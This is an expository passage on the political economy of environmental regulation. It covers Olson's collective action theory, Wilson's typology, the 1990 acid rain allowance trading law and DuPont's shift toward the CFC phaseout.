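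Trade associations are a better place to look for Olson's effect, since their members pay for something the whole industry shares. Drope and Hansen (2009), in *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups*, studied lobbying by American industry associations in 1999–2000 and found that more concentrated industries were more likely to have politically active associations. Hansen also co-wrote the study of individual firms, which covered the same election cycle. The two results are compatible if firms lobby by themselves mostly for their own benefit and use associations mostly for shared goals. But Barber and colleagues found nothing similar for association membership. Their question included chambers of commerce, which take members from many industries and often do little lobbying, so their test is probably weaker.

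Mergers provide another test because they change an industry's concentration over time. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2021), in *Political Power and Market Power*, matched American mergers with lobbying records from 1999 to 2017. Lobbying by the merging firms and their trade associations rose after mergers and stayed higher, while the evidence for campaign contributions was weaker. Comparing the same firms before and after a merger avoids many of the problems of comparing different industries, such as chemicals and retailing. But a merger also creates a bigger firm, so these results don't show whether firms lobby more because they have fewer rivals or because they have more at stake.

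### Polluting industries

*Polluters and collective action*, by Damania and his co-authors, proposes a reason why polluters might organise better than other industries, whatever their number. Firms that lobby together repeatedly can punish a free rider by refusing to cooperate with it later. In the model, polluting firms can make a stronger threat because they face environmental policy as well as the trade and tax policies that affect everyone, so a firm that cheats on one issue can lose cooperation on all of them.

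Suppose two firms value $1 in every future year the same as $1 today. By free riding on a tariff campaign, a firm gains $3 million now but loses $2 million a year from then on, because its rival stops cooperating. The future loss is worth only $2 million today, so the firm free rides. On environmental lobbying, it would gain $1 million now and lose future income worth $4 million today, so it cooperates. If the rival responds to any free riding by ending cooperation on both issues, a firm that free rides on both gains $4 million and loses $6 million, so both campaigns survive.

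In a test of the idea on American manufacturing industries, those with higher pollution control costs gave more through political action committees. This result held for several measures of lobbying and environmental policy. It fits the model, but there is a simpler explanation. An industry that spends a lot on pollution control has more to gain from weaker rules, so V is larger in Olson's formula, and its firms would give more even if they never punished free riders. Either way, the result suggests that opposition depends more on the cost of a rule than on the number of firms.

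In a related study, Hansen and colleagues found that companies criticised more often by environmental and citizens' groups were more politically active. Because the criticism might have been a reaction to the lobbying, they adjusted for this statistically. Criticism still predicted how much a firm spent on lobbying, but no longer predicted its campaign donations. A firm may therefore lobby because opponents have singled it out, and a few large producers make easier targets than thousands of small ones.

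Statistical tests also don't measure whether managers notice a threat in time. Hart (2003), in *Political Representation in Concentrated Industries*, examined the political history of IBM, Intel, Microsoft, America Online and Cisco, which all dominated their industries at some point. He concluded that Olson's theory had merit but was not enough by itself, and that it also mattered how executives divided their attention, what they saw as a threat and how information moved through the company. Microsoft had most of the market for personal computer operating systems long before it built a large lobbying operation in Washington, which it expanded greatly after the Justice Department sued it for antitrust violations in 1998. The formula assumes that a firm knows what it would gain from lobbying, but a firm that does not expect a rule has no reason to spend money fighting it.

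### Whether concentrated industries get lighter rules

Olson's argument was about who takes political action, and groups that lobby more do not necessarily win. A few researchers have looked at policy outcomes instead.

Salamon and Siegfried tested Olson's theory on taxes in *Economic Power and Political Influence* (1977). They compared 110 American mining and manufacturing industries, measuring each industry's influence by the share of its true profits that it paid in federal corporate income tax, since an industry that had won more special provisions would pay a smaller share. They also looked at state taxes on motor fuel. Industries with larger firms had more influence, while those with more concentrated markets had less. Larger industries also had less influence, which they took as support for Olson's view that large groups are at a disadvantage.

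They had an explanation for the result on concentration. They had originally expected concentrated industries to have more influence because these earn higher profits and so have more to spend on politics. Comparing industries with equal profits removed this advantage but left the visibility of the dominant firms, which might attract hostile attention or make politicians tire of them. Visibility could work against firms like DuPont in the same way in a fight over a pollution rule.

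Others have tested the theory on regulation. Magat, Krupnick and Harrington examined EPA rules in a 1986 book and rejected the idea that industry concentration explained them, according to Hansen and colleagues. In *Industry Size and Regulation*, Law and McLaughlin compared the number of regulatory restrictions that American states place on different industries. Their data come from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours less regulation. They found that larger industries had more restrictions, both within most states and when they compared the same industry across states. Neither average firm size nor the share of workers at the largest firms correlated significantly with the number of restrictions.

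One of their explanations is that regulating has a fixed cost, which a state is more likely to accept when the industry is large. But the number of restrictions is a crude measure of strictness. A single limit on lead in gasoline can cost an industry more than a hundred labelling rules, and some restrictions protect existing firms from new competitors.

The results on policy do not support the prediction that concentrated industries are the hardest to regulate, but they don't show that such industries are easy to regulate either. Law and McLaughlin found no relationship, and Salamon and Siegfried studied taxes, which did not require any industry to give up its product. The most consistent finding across the studies is that bigger firms are more active in politics, and Salamon and Siegfried also found them more successful. DuPont's influence over CFC policy may therefore have come more from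 its size than from having few competitors.

### Lobbying for private gains

The common reply to these disappointing results is that much lobbying isn't a collective effort. A company may want a government contract, a tax break that only it can use, or a favourable decision from an inspector. No other firm benefits, so nobody can free ride, and the number of competitors doesn't affect whether the lobbying is worth its cost.

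Hansen and colleagues found some support for this. Firms with larger government contracts were more likely to lobby, as were those with more federal court cases and dealings with regulators. These factors did not predict soft money donations, which went to a party as a whole and were a poor way to ask for a specific favour. Firms also spent more on lobbying, the more targeted activity. Those that lobbied spent about $1 million on average, compared with about $230,000 for those that gave soft money and $150,000 for those with political action committees.

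Taxes are another example. Barber and colleagues cite a study by Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, in which a 1% increase in a firm's lobbying spending went with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points in its tax rate. For a firm that spends $1 million on lobbying, that is a very large return on an extra $10,000. The estimate can't hold for big increases, or a firm could eliminate its taxes by raising its lobbying budget by half, but it suggests that a firm can gain a lot by lobbying on its own.

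Private gains can also make firms reluctant to lobby together. De Figueiredo and Tiller found that large companies lobbying the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, worried about revealing confidential information to other members of a trade association. Close rivals would worry about this more than firms that barely compete.

The reply limits where Olson's theory applies but does not refute it, since he never claimed that all lobbying was for shared benefits. Barber and colleagues suggest that concentration may explain only an industry's capacity to lobby together, while its motive depends on other things, such as falling sales or factories that would be expensive to move. A few large firms could then be well able to fight a rule and still choose not to.

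Pollution rules can also create private gains. When EPA decided to base CFC quotas on each firm's 1986 output, a producer that had done poorly that year would have had reason to ask for a different base year, at its competitors' expense. A limit on supply can also raise prices enough to make the rule profitable for the firms it binds, as the political scientists Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell argued about CFCs. In such cases, the few firms may spend their money arguing over the terms of the rule instead of trying to defeat it.

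## How laws that burden a few pass: Wilson's typology and the acid rain law

Olson's theory explains why a few firms should be good at opposing a rule, but Congress has often passed costly laws that well-organised industries opposed. The political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to explain such laws by looking at who would pay for a policy and who would benefit. He set out the idea in *Political Organizations* (1973) and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of studies he edited. According to Contemporary Thinkers' web page on the second book, he had sent students to examine regulatory agencies because he doubted "capture" theory, which holds that industries come to control their regulators.

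A law's costs and benefits can each fall on a few people or firms, or on many. Wilson expected each of the four combinations to produce its own kind of politics.

| | A few bear the costs | Many share the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few get the benefits** | Interest-group politics (labour law) | Client politics (airline regulation before 1978) |
| **Many share the benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics (car safety, pollution control) | Majoritarian politics (Social Security) |

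In client politics, a small group gains at everyone else's expense. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air fares and routes and let no new company join the major national airlines. The airlines avoided competition, and each passenger paid somewhat more. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, explains that Wilson expected an industry in this position to keep quiet, because publicity might lead those who bore the cost to organise.

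Interest-group politics sets one organised group against another. A 1935 law gave American unions new rights against employers, and a 1947 law gave employers some of their power back. Wilson expected neither side to win permanently, so the two sides would keep renegotiating the law like a contract.

Social Security is an example of majoritarian politics because almost all workers pay the tax and almost all expect a pension. No small group has much to gain by lobbying for or against it, so the argument is mostly about whether government should run such a program at all.

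Pollution control usually falls under entrepreneurial politics, where a few firms bear the costs and the whole population benefits. By Olson's reasoning such laws should fail. Wilson argued that a politician or activist can do the organising that the public will not do for itself. He also expected these laws to be strict, because their supporters win by campaigning against an evil, preferably one they can blame on a named company, and compromising with that company would weaken the moral appeal.

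### What a policy entrepreneur does

A policy entrepreneur spends time, money and reputation to get a policy adopted, hoping for votes, influence or personal satisfaction in return. Schroeder notes that Olson accepted the idea in the 1971 edition of his book and thought it enriched his theory.

In the earlier example, a rule would cost five firms $100 million and bring 250 million people $2 each. An activist who tried to collect even 10 cents from each of those people would spend more on postage than the campaign raised. A senator has an easier task because the senator wants votes, which people already at the polling station can give for free. The senator only needs to make sure enough voters know who supported the rule and who opposed it.

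The consumer advocate Ralph Nader showed how to do this. In 1965 he published a book accusing carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed a federal car safety law that September. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, uses the work of another political scientist, Douglas Arnold, to explain Nader's influence. Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, the press repeated the labels, and challengers used them against sitting members. After this had worked a few times, the threat alone was often enough, even though Nader never organised consumers in large numbers. Environmental groups copied the method by listing the legislators with the worst records as the "Dirty Dozen".

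The method works best when the costs seem to fall on somebody else. Politicians in New York and New England spent years promoting acid rain controls that power plants in the Midwest would have to pay for. It helps when there are few polluters, since "the auto industry" is easier to blame than 111 million drivers.

Crises help such laws pass by drawing public attention. An oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out in January 1969, and that June an oil slick on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire. In April 1970 about 20 million Americans joined the first Earth Day. Firms with good lobbyists have their greatest advantage when a committee settles technical details and nobody else is watching. Melnick quotes Greg Wetstone of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group: "When the media pays attention, we win." Wetstone added that his side lost when the issues were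 highly technical or settled in private.

Regulated firms remain after public attention fades. Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions begin as crusaders and end by surrendering to the industries they regulate. According to Melnick, the reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew this argument and tried to write laws that would outlast the public's interest. They included strict deadlines and let private citizens sue an agency that missed them. Congressional committees also called EPA officials to testify between 50 and 100 times a year in the 1970s and 1980s. Melnick thinks the reformers largely succeeded, since environmental rules became stricter over time.

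### Why the laws of 1969 to 1973 passed

Scholars disagree about what the policy entrepreneurs of this period appealed to. In Farber's "republican moment" account, they appealed to the public's sense of the common good. Earth Day fits this account, as does the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which did little for anyone's health or income.

Schroeder objects that this account rests on elimination. Its supporters assume that self-interest could not have produced the laws and conclude that public spirit must have. He tries to show that self-interest could have done it, starting from a standard formula for the reward a person gets from voting:

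R = p × b − c + d

Here b is what the voter gains if the preferred candidate wins, p is the chance that this one vote decides the election, c is the cost of voting, and d is the satisfaction of taking part. Suppose cleaner air is worth $1,000 to a voter, and the chance of deciding the election is one in ten million. Then p × b is a hundredth of a cent, which is less than the cost of walking to the polling station. Voting for environmental reasons therefore seems irrational unless d is large, and Schroeder thinks it was, because people enjoyed belonging to a hopeful movement at a time of war and riots.

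Schroeder has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on d. About 73 million people voted in the 1968 presidential election, most of them for reasons that had nothing to do with pollution. Once people have decided to vote, even a modest concern about pollution can decide which candidate they choose. Seven national conservation groups had 124,000 members in 1960 and 819,000 in 1969. By 1972, eleven groups had more than 1.1 million. He supposes that four times as many people as belonged to these groups would vote on the issue, which makes a bloc of four to five million, or 5% to 7% of voters. The multiplier is a guess, but Richard Nixon had won in 1968 by only about half a million votes, so a far smaller bloc would have been worth pursuing.

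In *Self-Interest, Politics, and the Environment*, a reply to Schroeder, Hornstein disputes Schroeder's suggestion that people join a cause when they believe it will fail without them. Hornstein compares this to the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter will stay if he trusts the others to stay. But nobody in a movement of a million people is indispensable in this way. If Schroeder were right, local groups should have organised best, yet Congress stepped in because the states had done so little. Hornstein also points out that the newer environmental groups relied more on lawsuits and foundation money than on their members. He attributes part of the 1972 pesticide law to public outrage at the industry and its friends in government.

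Hornstein's objections make it doubtful that self-interest explains why people joined environmental groups. They do much less to weaken the argument about people who were going to vote anyway, because that argument doesn't depend on anyone joining a group.

Neither account explains why the industries lost. Melnick comes closest by describing competition between the parties. Senator Edmund Muskie chaired the subcommittee on air and water pollution and was the front-runner for the Democratic presidential nomination. Nixon tried to pre-empt him by proposing binding national air quality standards, and activists were criticising Muskie as too weak, so he and his staff wrote a harsher bill that included the 90% cut in car exhaust. Nixon signed it. Industry could normally expect one party to defend it, but in 1970 each party was trying to outdo the other on pollution. After signing, Nixon's administration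 pressed EPA to go slowly, which was probably closer to what it had wanted.

Melnick links this bidding to divided government, in which one party holds the White House and the other controls Congress. That can't be the whole cause, because the country also had divided government for much of the 1950s and 1980s without passing comparable clean air laws. The parties must also have believed that voters were watching.

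Business was also poorly prepared to lobby. Fewer than 200 companies had registered lobbyists in Washington in 1971, compared with almost 2,500 in 1982. Many firms, like Microsoft before its antitrust case, could have lobbied but did not yet see a reason to. The industries that faced the acid rain bills of the 1980s had learned from the previous decade.

Some economists see more self-interest in the laws than these accounts do. Libecap (2024), in *Where's Coase?*, argues that political agents shaped the clean air laws of 1970, 1977 and 1990 through rent-seeking, the pursuit of gains from government decisions instead of from production. He asks why Congress chose detailed federal rules over bargaining between polluters and their victims, so his argument is more about the form of the laws than why they passed. Oates and Portney (2001), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy*, mention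 a claim that industry wanted federal standards in 1970 to stop states from setting stricter and inconsistent ones. But they think it misleading to say that polluters instigate environmental law, which often costs them a lot of money. Melnick agrees that firms sometimes profit from regulation but seldom start it.

### How one pollutant can fit several types

Past laws are easy to sort into Wilson's four types, but the types are much harder to use for prediction. If Congress regulates an industry, the law is a case of entrepreneurial politics, and if Congress does nothing, a supporter of the theory can say that no entrepreneur came forward. Nobody has an independent way to count potential entrepreneurs beforehand. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, a set of University of Utah course notes, calls the typology "not a robust theory to predict outcomes" and suggests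 that it is more useful for seeing how an issue might move from one type to another, for example when a disaster frightens the public.

Gustavsson raises the deeper problem that who bears the costs and who benefits depends on the starting point. Suppose Sweden considers cutting a high earner's top tax rate from 65% to 60%. Compared with having no income tax, the 60% rate benefits the many at the expense of the few. Compared with last year's rate, it does the reverse. He thinks the people involved see it the second way, but the typology doesn't specify which comparison to use. Wilson did distinguish new policies from changes to old ones, but Gustavsson doubts that this helps in a country where government is already involved in almost everything.

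An acid rain bill's place in Wilson's typology can depend heavily on its terms. Several bills that Congress considered in the 1980s included a national tax on electricity, so that the whole country would help pay to clean up Midwestern plants. The table below compares the two ways of paying, assuming a clean-up cost of $4 billion a year and national power plant emissions of 16 million tons. The figures for emissions per person in the mid-1980s come from *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998).

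| State | Sulphur dioxide per person (pounds a year) | Cost per person if states pay in proportion to emissions | Cost per person if the whole country shares equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 1,030 | $129 | $16 |
| Indiana | 551 | $69 | $16 |
| Ohio | 426 | $53 | $16 |
| New York | 45 | $6 | $16 |
| California | 0.5 | 6 cents | $16 |

The figures are only illustrative. West Virginia, for instance, sells much of its electricity to other states, so its own residents would not have paid the full $129. Both columns cover the same pollutant and the same plants, but the politics depend on who pays. If the Midwest pays, the bill is entrepreneurial politics, or perhaps interest-group politics between regions. Spreading the cost across everybody brings it much closer to majoritarian politics, but gives every state that had already cleaned up a reason to oppose it, and western and northeastern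 states did oppose the tax.

### The 1977 scrubber rule and the blocked bills

The coal industry had already shown that it could turn an environmental law to its advantage. Under the 1971 standard, a new coal plant could release at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide for each million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in its fuel. The cheapest way to comply was often to buy low-sulphur coal, much of it from the West, which threatened the high-sulphur mines of the Midwest and northern Appalachia.

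Congress changed the law in 1977, and EPA then wrote a rule for plants built after 1978. These plants still had to meet the 1.2-pound limit, but they also had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise produce, or 70% if their emissions ended up below 0.6 pounds. In practice, every new coal plant needed a scrubber. A plant burning dirty coal that would produce 8 pounds could legally scrub out 90% and release 0.8 pounds, but a plant that released the same amount by burning clean western coal without a scrubber broke the rule.

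Environmentalists wanted stricter standards for new plants, and eastern coal companies and miners wanted to keep their customers, so both groups supported the same rule. Melnick describes this as an alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists want the law to close bars on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want it because they can then sell more illegal liquor. Melnick thinks the bootleggers are usually the junior partners, and he notes that coal interests could not have won in 1977 without the environmentalists.

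The rule may have made the air dirtier. It made new plants more expensive, so utilities had more reason to keep running old ones, which faced much weaker limits. By 1985, units that did not meet even the 1971 standard released 83% of the sulphur dioxide from American power plants.

Canada, the northeastern states and environmental groups began pressing for controls on the old plants in the late 1970s. Many bills followed in the 1980s, generally calling for cuts of 6 to 12 million tons a year from 1980 levels, but none passed. The costs would have fallen on a few Midwestern states, where forecasters expected large rises in electricity prices. High-sulphur coal states generally opposed any new controls.

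A few well-placed politicians were mostly responsible for blocking acid rain controls. Robert Byrd, who led the Senate Democrats, represented West Virginia, which burned high-sulphur coal and sold it to others. President Ronald Reagan generally opposed environmental regulation. In the House, bills had to pass through the Energy and Commerce Committee, which John Dingell of Michigan chaired from 1981. Dingell's main concern was the car industry, which had almost nothing to do with acid rain. He expected any bill amending the Clean Air Act to also tighten exhaust limits, so he stopped all such bills.

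The plants' small number may not fully explain why they won. Utilities could usually pass higher costs on to their customers, with the approval of state regulators. Those customers and the miners had at least as much to lose, and both groups were large and concentrated in particular states. Such groups have a good deal of power in American politics because every state has two senators and a committee chair can block a bill alone.

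### The deal in 1990

The same plants were in the same states when the law passed in 1990, so the number of emitters can't explain the timing. Public opinion and the people in charge had changed. Between 1981 and 1989, the share of Americans who agreed that environmental standards "cannot be too high", whatever the cost, rose from 45% to 80%. Sierra Club membership grew from 180,000 in 1980 to about 553,000 around 1990, according to Melnick's essay, and figures the club gave Joskow and Schmalensee implied an even steeper rise. Employment in eastern coal mines fell from about 202,000 to 115,000 over the decade. George H. W. Bush won the presidency in 1988 after promising to be "the Environmental President". George Mitchell of Maine, a strong supporter of acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as Senate leader.

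Scientific evidence seems to have mattered much less. Congress's research programme on acid rain had spent about $600 million by the end of 1990, but Joskow and Schmalensee found no visible effect of its work on that year's debate.

In 1989 the administration proposed a scheme of tradable allowances, which the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group, had been promoting. Dingell still chaired the House committee, and New Englanders held only 2 of its 43 seats. They held 5 of 16 on the Senate committee, which approved a strong bill by 15 votes to 1. Bush threatened to veto the bill as too expensive, and it fared poorly on the Senate floor. In February 1990 Mitchell began private negotiations between senators and administration officials. Public pressure had made a law likely, but the people most affected settled its terms in private, as Wilson would have expected in interest-group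 politics.

Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments, the acid rain part of the final law, listed the 261 dirtiest generating units by name and the number of allowances each would get. In the first phase, from 1995 to 1999, the basic formula was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million Btu of fuel that a unit had burned in an average year from 1985 to 1987. For example, a unit of about 500 megawatts that burned 30 trillion Btu a year and released 4 pounds per million Btu would have emitted 60,000 tons a year. It would receive 37,500 allowances, each good for one ton. Its owner could cut emissions by 22,500 tons or buy allowances for the difference. If the owner switched to coal that released 1.6 pounds per million Btu, the unit would emit 24,000 tons, leaving 13,500 allowances to sell or save.

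The law gave allowances to plants "without cost to the recipient", according to the official text on GovInfo. Officials expected the full programme's allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year. Whether this was a gift or a burden depends on the baseline, as in Gustavsson's tax example. The owners were billions of dollars better off than if they had needed to buy permits at auction, but worse off than in the previous year, when they could pollute for free.

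Free allowances made bargaining easier because they separated the question of who paid from that of how much pollution to allow. Congress could give Ohio's plants more allowances without raising the national cap, as long as it took them from someone else. The negotiators enforced this with a rule they called the "ratchet", which scaled nearly all second-phase allocations down to a fixed total. EPA later had to cut them by almost 10%. If a senator won 10,000 extra allowances for a plant back home, the ratchet reduced every other plant's allocation by about 0.1%, a loss that hardly anyone would fight over. Although the law as a whole imposed concentrated costs, the allocation of allowances worked like client politics, and the law ended up with about 30 special provisions for the second phase.

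Some of these favours went to the states that had resisted longest:

- In the first phase, listed units in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared an extra 200,000 allowances a year, apart from three plants that the law excluded, according to the copy of the statute on Justia, a legal website. At the price officials expected, these would have been worth roughly $110 million a year.
- From 2000, listed units in ten states shared a further 50,000 a year, as GovInfo's text shows. The ten states had produced about 11 million of the 16 million tons that power plants emitted in the mid-1980s, and they had 20 of the 100 senators.
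- Utilities that installed scrubbers in the first phase, instead of switching to low-sulphur coal, received bonus allowances. To pay for these, Senate negotiators started the programme a year earlier than the administration had proposed and gave the extra reductions back as bonuses.

Joskow and Schmalensee compared the final allocation with what each state would have received under simpler formulas. They found that the states that produced and burned high-sulphur coal got fewer allowances than under plausible alternatives, so the big polluters did less well than this list suggests on its own. Some of these states may have accepted fewer allowances in later years in exchange for more in 1995–99. Major coal states seem to have cared more about help for miners and continued demand for their coal, which is what the scrubber bonus was for. States outside this group also received favours. Eight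 units joined the list late in the process, and two of them, in Wisconsin, had shut down in 1988, so they had allowances but no emissions to cover.

Congress never voted on the allocation separately. Joskow and Schmalensee estimated how each member would have voted if members had cared only about their own state's or district's allowances, and found that the final version would have beaten the alternatives. This is consistent with the favours having helped to hold a majority together, but it doesn't prove that the bill would have failed without them. Schmalensee had helped to prepare the administration's proposals, and Joskow had served on the committee that advised EPA on carrying out the law, but their results rest mainly on public data about individual plants.

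Byrd made a last attempt to protect high-sulphur coal miners by proposing generous payments for those who lost their jobs because of the law, but the Senate rejected his amendment by a single vote. Two senators who represented no such miners, and who had poor records on both labour and environmental issues, voted for it. Joskow and Schmalensee suspect that these two wanted the amendment to pass so that Bush would veto the bill, as he had threatened to do if it was included. Congress instead authorised $250 million for displaced workers of all kinds, and the government had spent less than $29 million of it by May 1995.

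The number and size of the plants made this bargain much easier. Power plants produced about 70% of American sulphur dioxide in 1985. Smelters, paper mills, diesel engines and many kinds of boilers produced the rest, and Congress never seriously considered requiring them to join. These sources were mostly smaller and more varied, and the government had no systematic record of their past emissions from which to calculate allowances. For power plants it had figures on each unit's fuel and emissions, and the new chimney monitors would keep those figures accurate.

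But good records seem to have mattered more than having very few sources to regulate. EPA's database for the second phase covered 3,842 existing and planned units, far more than the 110 plants of the first phase, and the same method still worked.

### Emissions, cost and what the allowances were worth

The plants cut their emissions faster than the law required. In 1995 the units in the programme released about 5.3 million tons, although they held allowances for about 8.7 million. Their owners saved the unused allowances for the stricter second phase. By 2007, emissions from all power plants had fallen below 9 million tons, roughly the level of the permanent cap.

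The programme also cost less than expected. Forecasts from around 1990 mostly put the full programme's cost at $3 billion to $7 billion a year, while later estimates were closer to $1 billion to $2 billion. Allowances officials had expected to be worth around $550 each traded for roughly $150 in the mid-1990s. At that price, a year's national supply was worth about $1.3 billion instead of $5 billion, and the extra allowances for Illinois, Indiana and Ohio were worth about $30 million instead of $110 million.

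Trading explains only part of the saving. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute a substantial part to the earlier deregulation of the railways. Railways had been freer to set their own rates since 1980, and competition made it much cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest. Some plants would have switched to it without any law, so the programme caused less of the fall in emissions than a before-and-after comparison suggests. Utility emissions had also been declining since the mid-1970s, even as coal use grew. Still, the law let plants take advantage of cheap western coal. A law requiring scrubbers everywhere, as some bills of the 1980s proposed, would have made them pay for equipment they did not need.

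This makes the harm done by the delay hard to judge. The first phase was meant to cut emissions by about 3.5 million tons a year. If Congress had passed the same law eight years earlier, on the same timetable, that phase alone might have prevented about 28 million tons of emissions. But a law passed in 1982 would probably have been less flexible and more expensive.

Schmalensee and Stavins also write that the government "did the right thing for the wrong reason". The campaign for the law was about lakes and forests, but most of the law's measured benefits have come from fewer early deaths, because people breathed in fewer fine particles. Many of those who benefited lived in the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states, downwind of the plants. Opponents in the 1980s presented the issue as Ohio paying for Vermont's lakes. If voters in Ohio had known how much their own health would improve, the costs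 and benefits would have looked less lopsided there, and the bills might have been harder to block.

The law stated that allowances were not property rights, so Congress could reduce or abolish them without paying compensation. After 2005, new EPA rules and court decisions imposed tighter limits on many of the same plants, which left them with little use for spare allowances. By 2012 an allowance sold for less than a dollar.

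## When producers gain from the rule: the CFC phaseout

The free allowances in the acid rain law softened the opposition of firms that expected to lose from it. Other firms need no compensation because they profit from regulation. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, call such cases "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own profit. In these cases each customer pays a little more, and the rule tends to last because the firms want to keep it. In "Olsonian" cases, a few firms bear the costs while the public benefits, so the firms keep fighting the rule and it is unstable. Compensating the firms can give them roughly the same incentives as those in a Stiglerian case.

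Oye and Maxwell (1993) write of "cartelization by regulation" in *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, the conference version of the argument. Firms in a concentrated industry would often earn more if they all cut output to raise the price. But antitrust law forbids them to agree on this, each has a reason to cheat, and high prices attract new competitors. A legal limit on output solves all three problems, since the government enforces it and a newcomer cannot produce without a quota. Oye and Maxwell acknowledge that the arrangement comes at the expense of consumers and would-be competitors.

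DuPont's CFC quota shows how much a limit could be worth. In 1986, the base year, its share was about 139 million kilograms. This example assumes that DuPont earned 10 cents on each kilogram. The price rises in the table are also assumptions, but all are below the $5.48 a kilogram that EPA treated as the maximum.

| Limit | DuPont's output (million kg a year) | Price rise per kg | DuPont's profit a year |
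|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 output, before any price rise | 139.4 | None | $14 million |
| 80% of 1986 output | 111.5 | $1 | $123 million |
| 50% of 1986 output | 69.7 | $3 | $216 million |
| Complete phaseout | 0 | – | Nothing |

With such a thin margin, a price rise of 10 cents would make up for losing half the output. But these scarcity profits disappear when production stops, so a company that cared only about them would support a partial cut and oppose a ban. DuPont eventually supported a ban, so it needed something to sell afterwards.

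### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for more than a decade. After Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, chemical companies spent $3 million to $5 million on research into it, and DuPont asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for the results. One of its spokesmen said that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

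In 1975, before the government acted, the CFC producers' customers began to abandon the chemicals. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans, and other companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Maxwell and Briscoe trace the industry's later weakness to this loss. American producers were left with excess factory capacity and could not raise prices, which stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade. European governments refused to adopt the American ban on CFCs in spray cans, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France could keep selling to that market. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the global market.

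EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the limits to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont responded by helping set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobbying group of producers and industrial users. The pressure for regulation soon faded anyway. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, but it lowered its estimate to 2% to 4% in its 1982 and 1983 reports, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont also stopped funding its search for substitutes, on which it had spent some $70 million in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its chemists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

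In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", which no model had predicted. The following June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, estimated how growing CFC production would affect the ozone layer and found significant losses in almost every scenario. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986, after the Alliance announced a similar change of position, DuPont said it would support international limits on CFC production.

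DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the most common types, earned little, and large customers received big discounts. The leading substitutes were HCFCs, which contain hydrogen and mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine. Making them required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, so producers expected little competition and prices 5 to 10 times those of the two CFCs. Nobody would pay that much while CFCs were freely available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

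The higher price would hardly matter to most buyers of the finished goods. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contained a kilogram of CFCs in its coolant and foam insulation, at about $1.50 a kilogram. A substitute at 5 to 10 times the price would add $6 to $13.50 to the cost, or about 1% to 2%. Manufacturers worried more about having to change their designs too quickly or equipment becoming obsolete.

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and was seeking a treaty to exploit it. They reluctantly accepted limits on world production, but only at levels that would let output keep growing for a while. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. DuPont wanted assurances that European producers would not gain an advantage, since a limit only in the United States could have repeated its experience with the spray-can ban.

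DuPont supported a treaty but preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while EPA wanted one of about 10. The company accepted the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut partly because Congress or EPA might have imposed something stricter. Even then, it said publicly that the science justified a limit on production but not an immediate reduction.

### Whether science or profit decided

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Earlier models had not predicted such losses until much later. McFarland was the only member of the panel from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont end almost all its CFC production, and within days the company announced that it would.

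DuPont said it had based its decision on the science. One of its managers, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. The timing partly supports him, since earlier that month DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, had told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. CFCs provided only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the company could afford to act on the science.

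Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont had in effect made the decision in 1986, when it committed to substitutes, and that the panel's report only accelerated it. Managers knew that governments would respond to the report by tightening the limits. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs argued that if the company waited, another producer would announce a phaseout first and get the credit. Falkner adds that the report did not require any particular policy, and most industrial users of CFCs continued to defend the limits agreed in Montreal.

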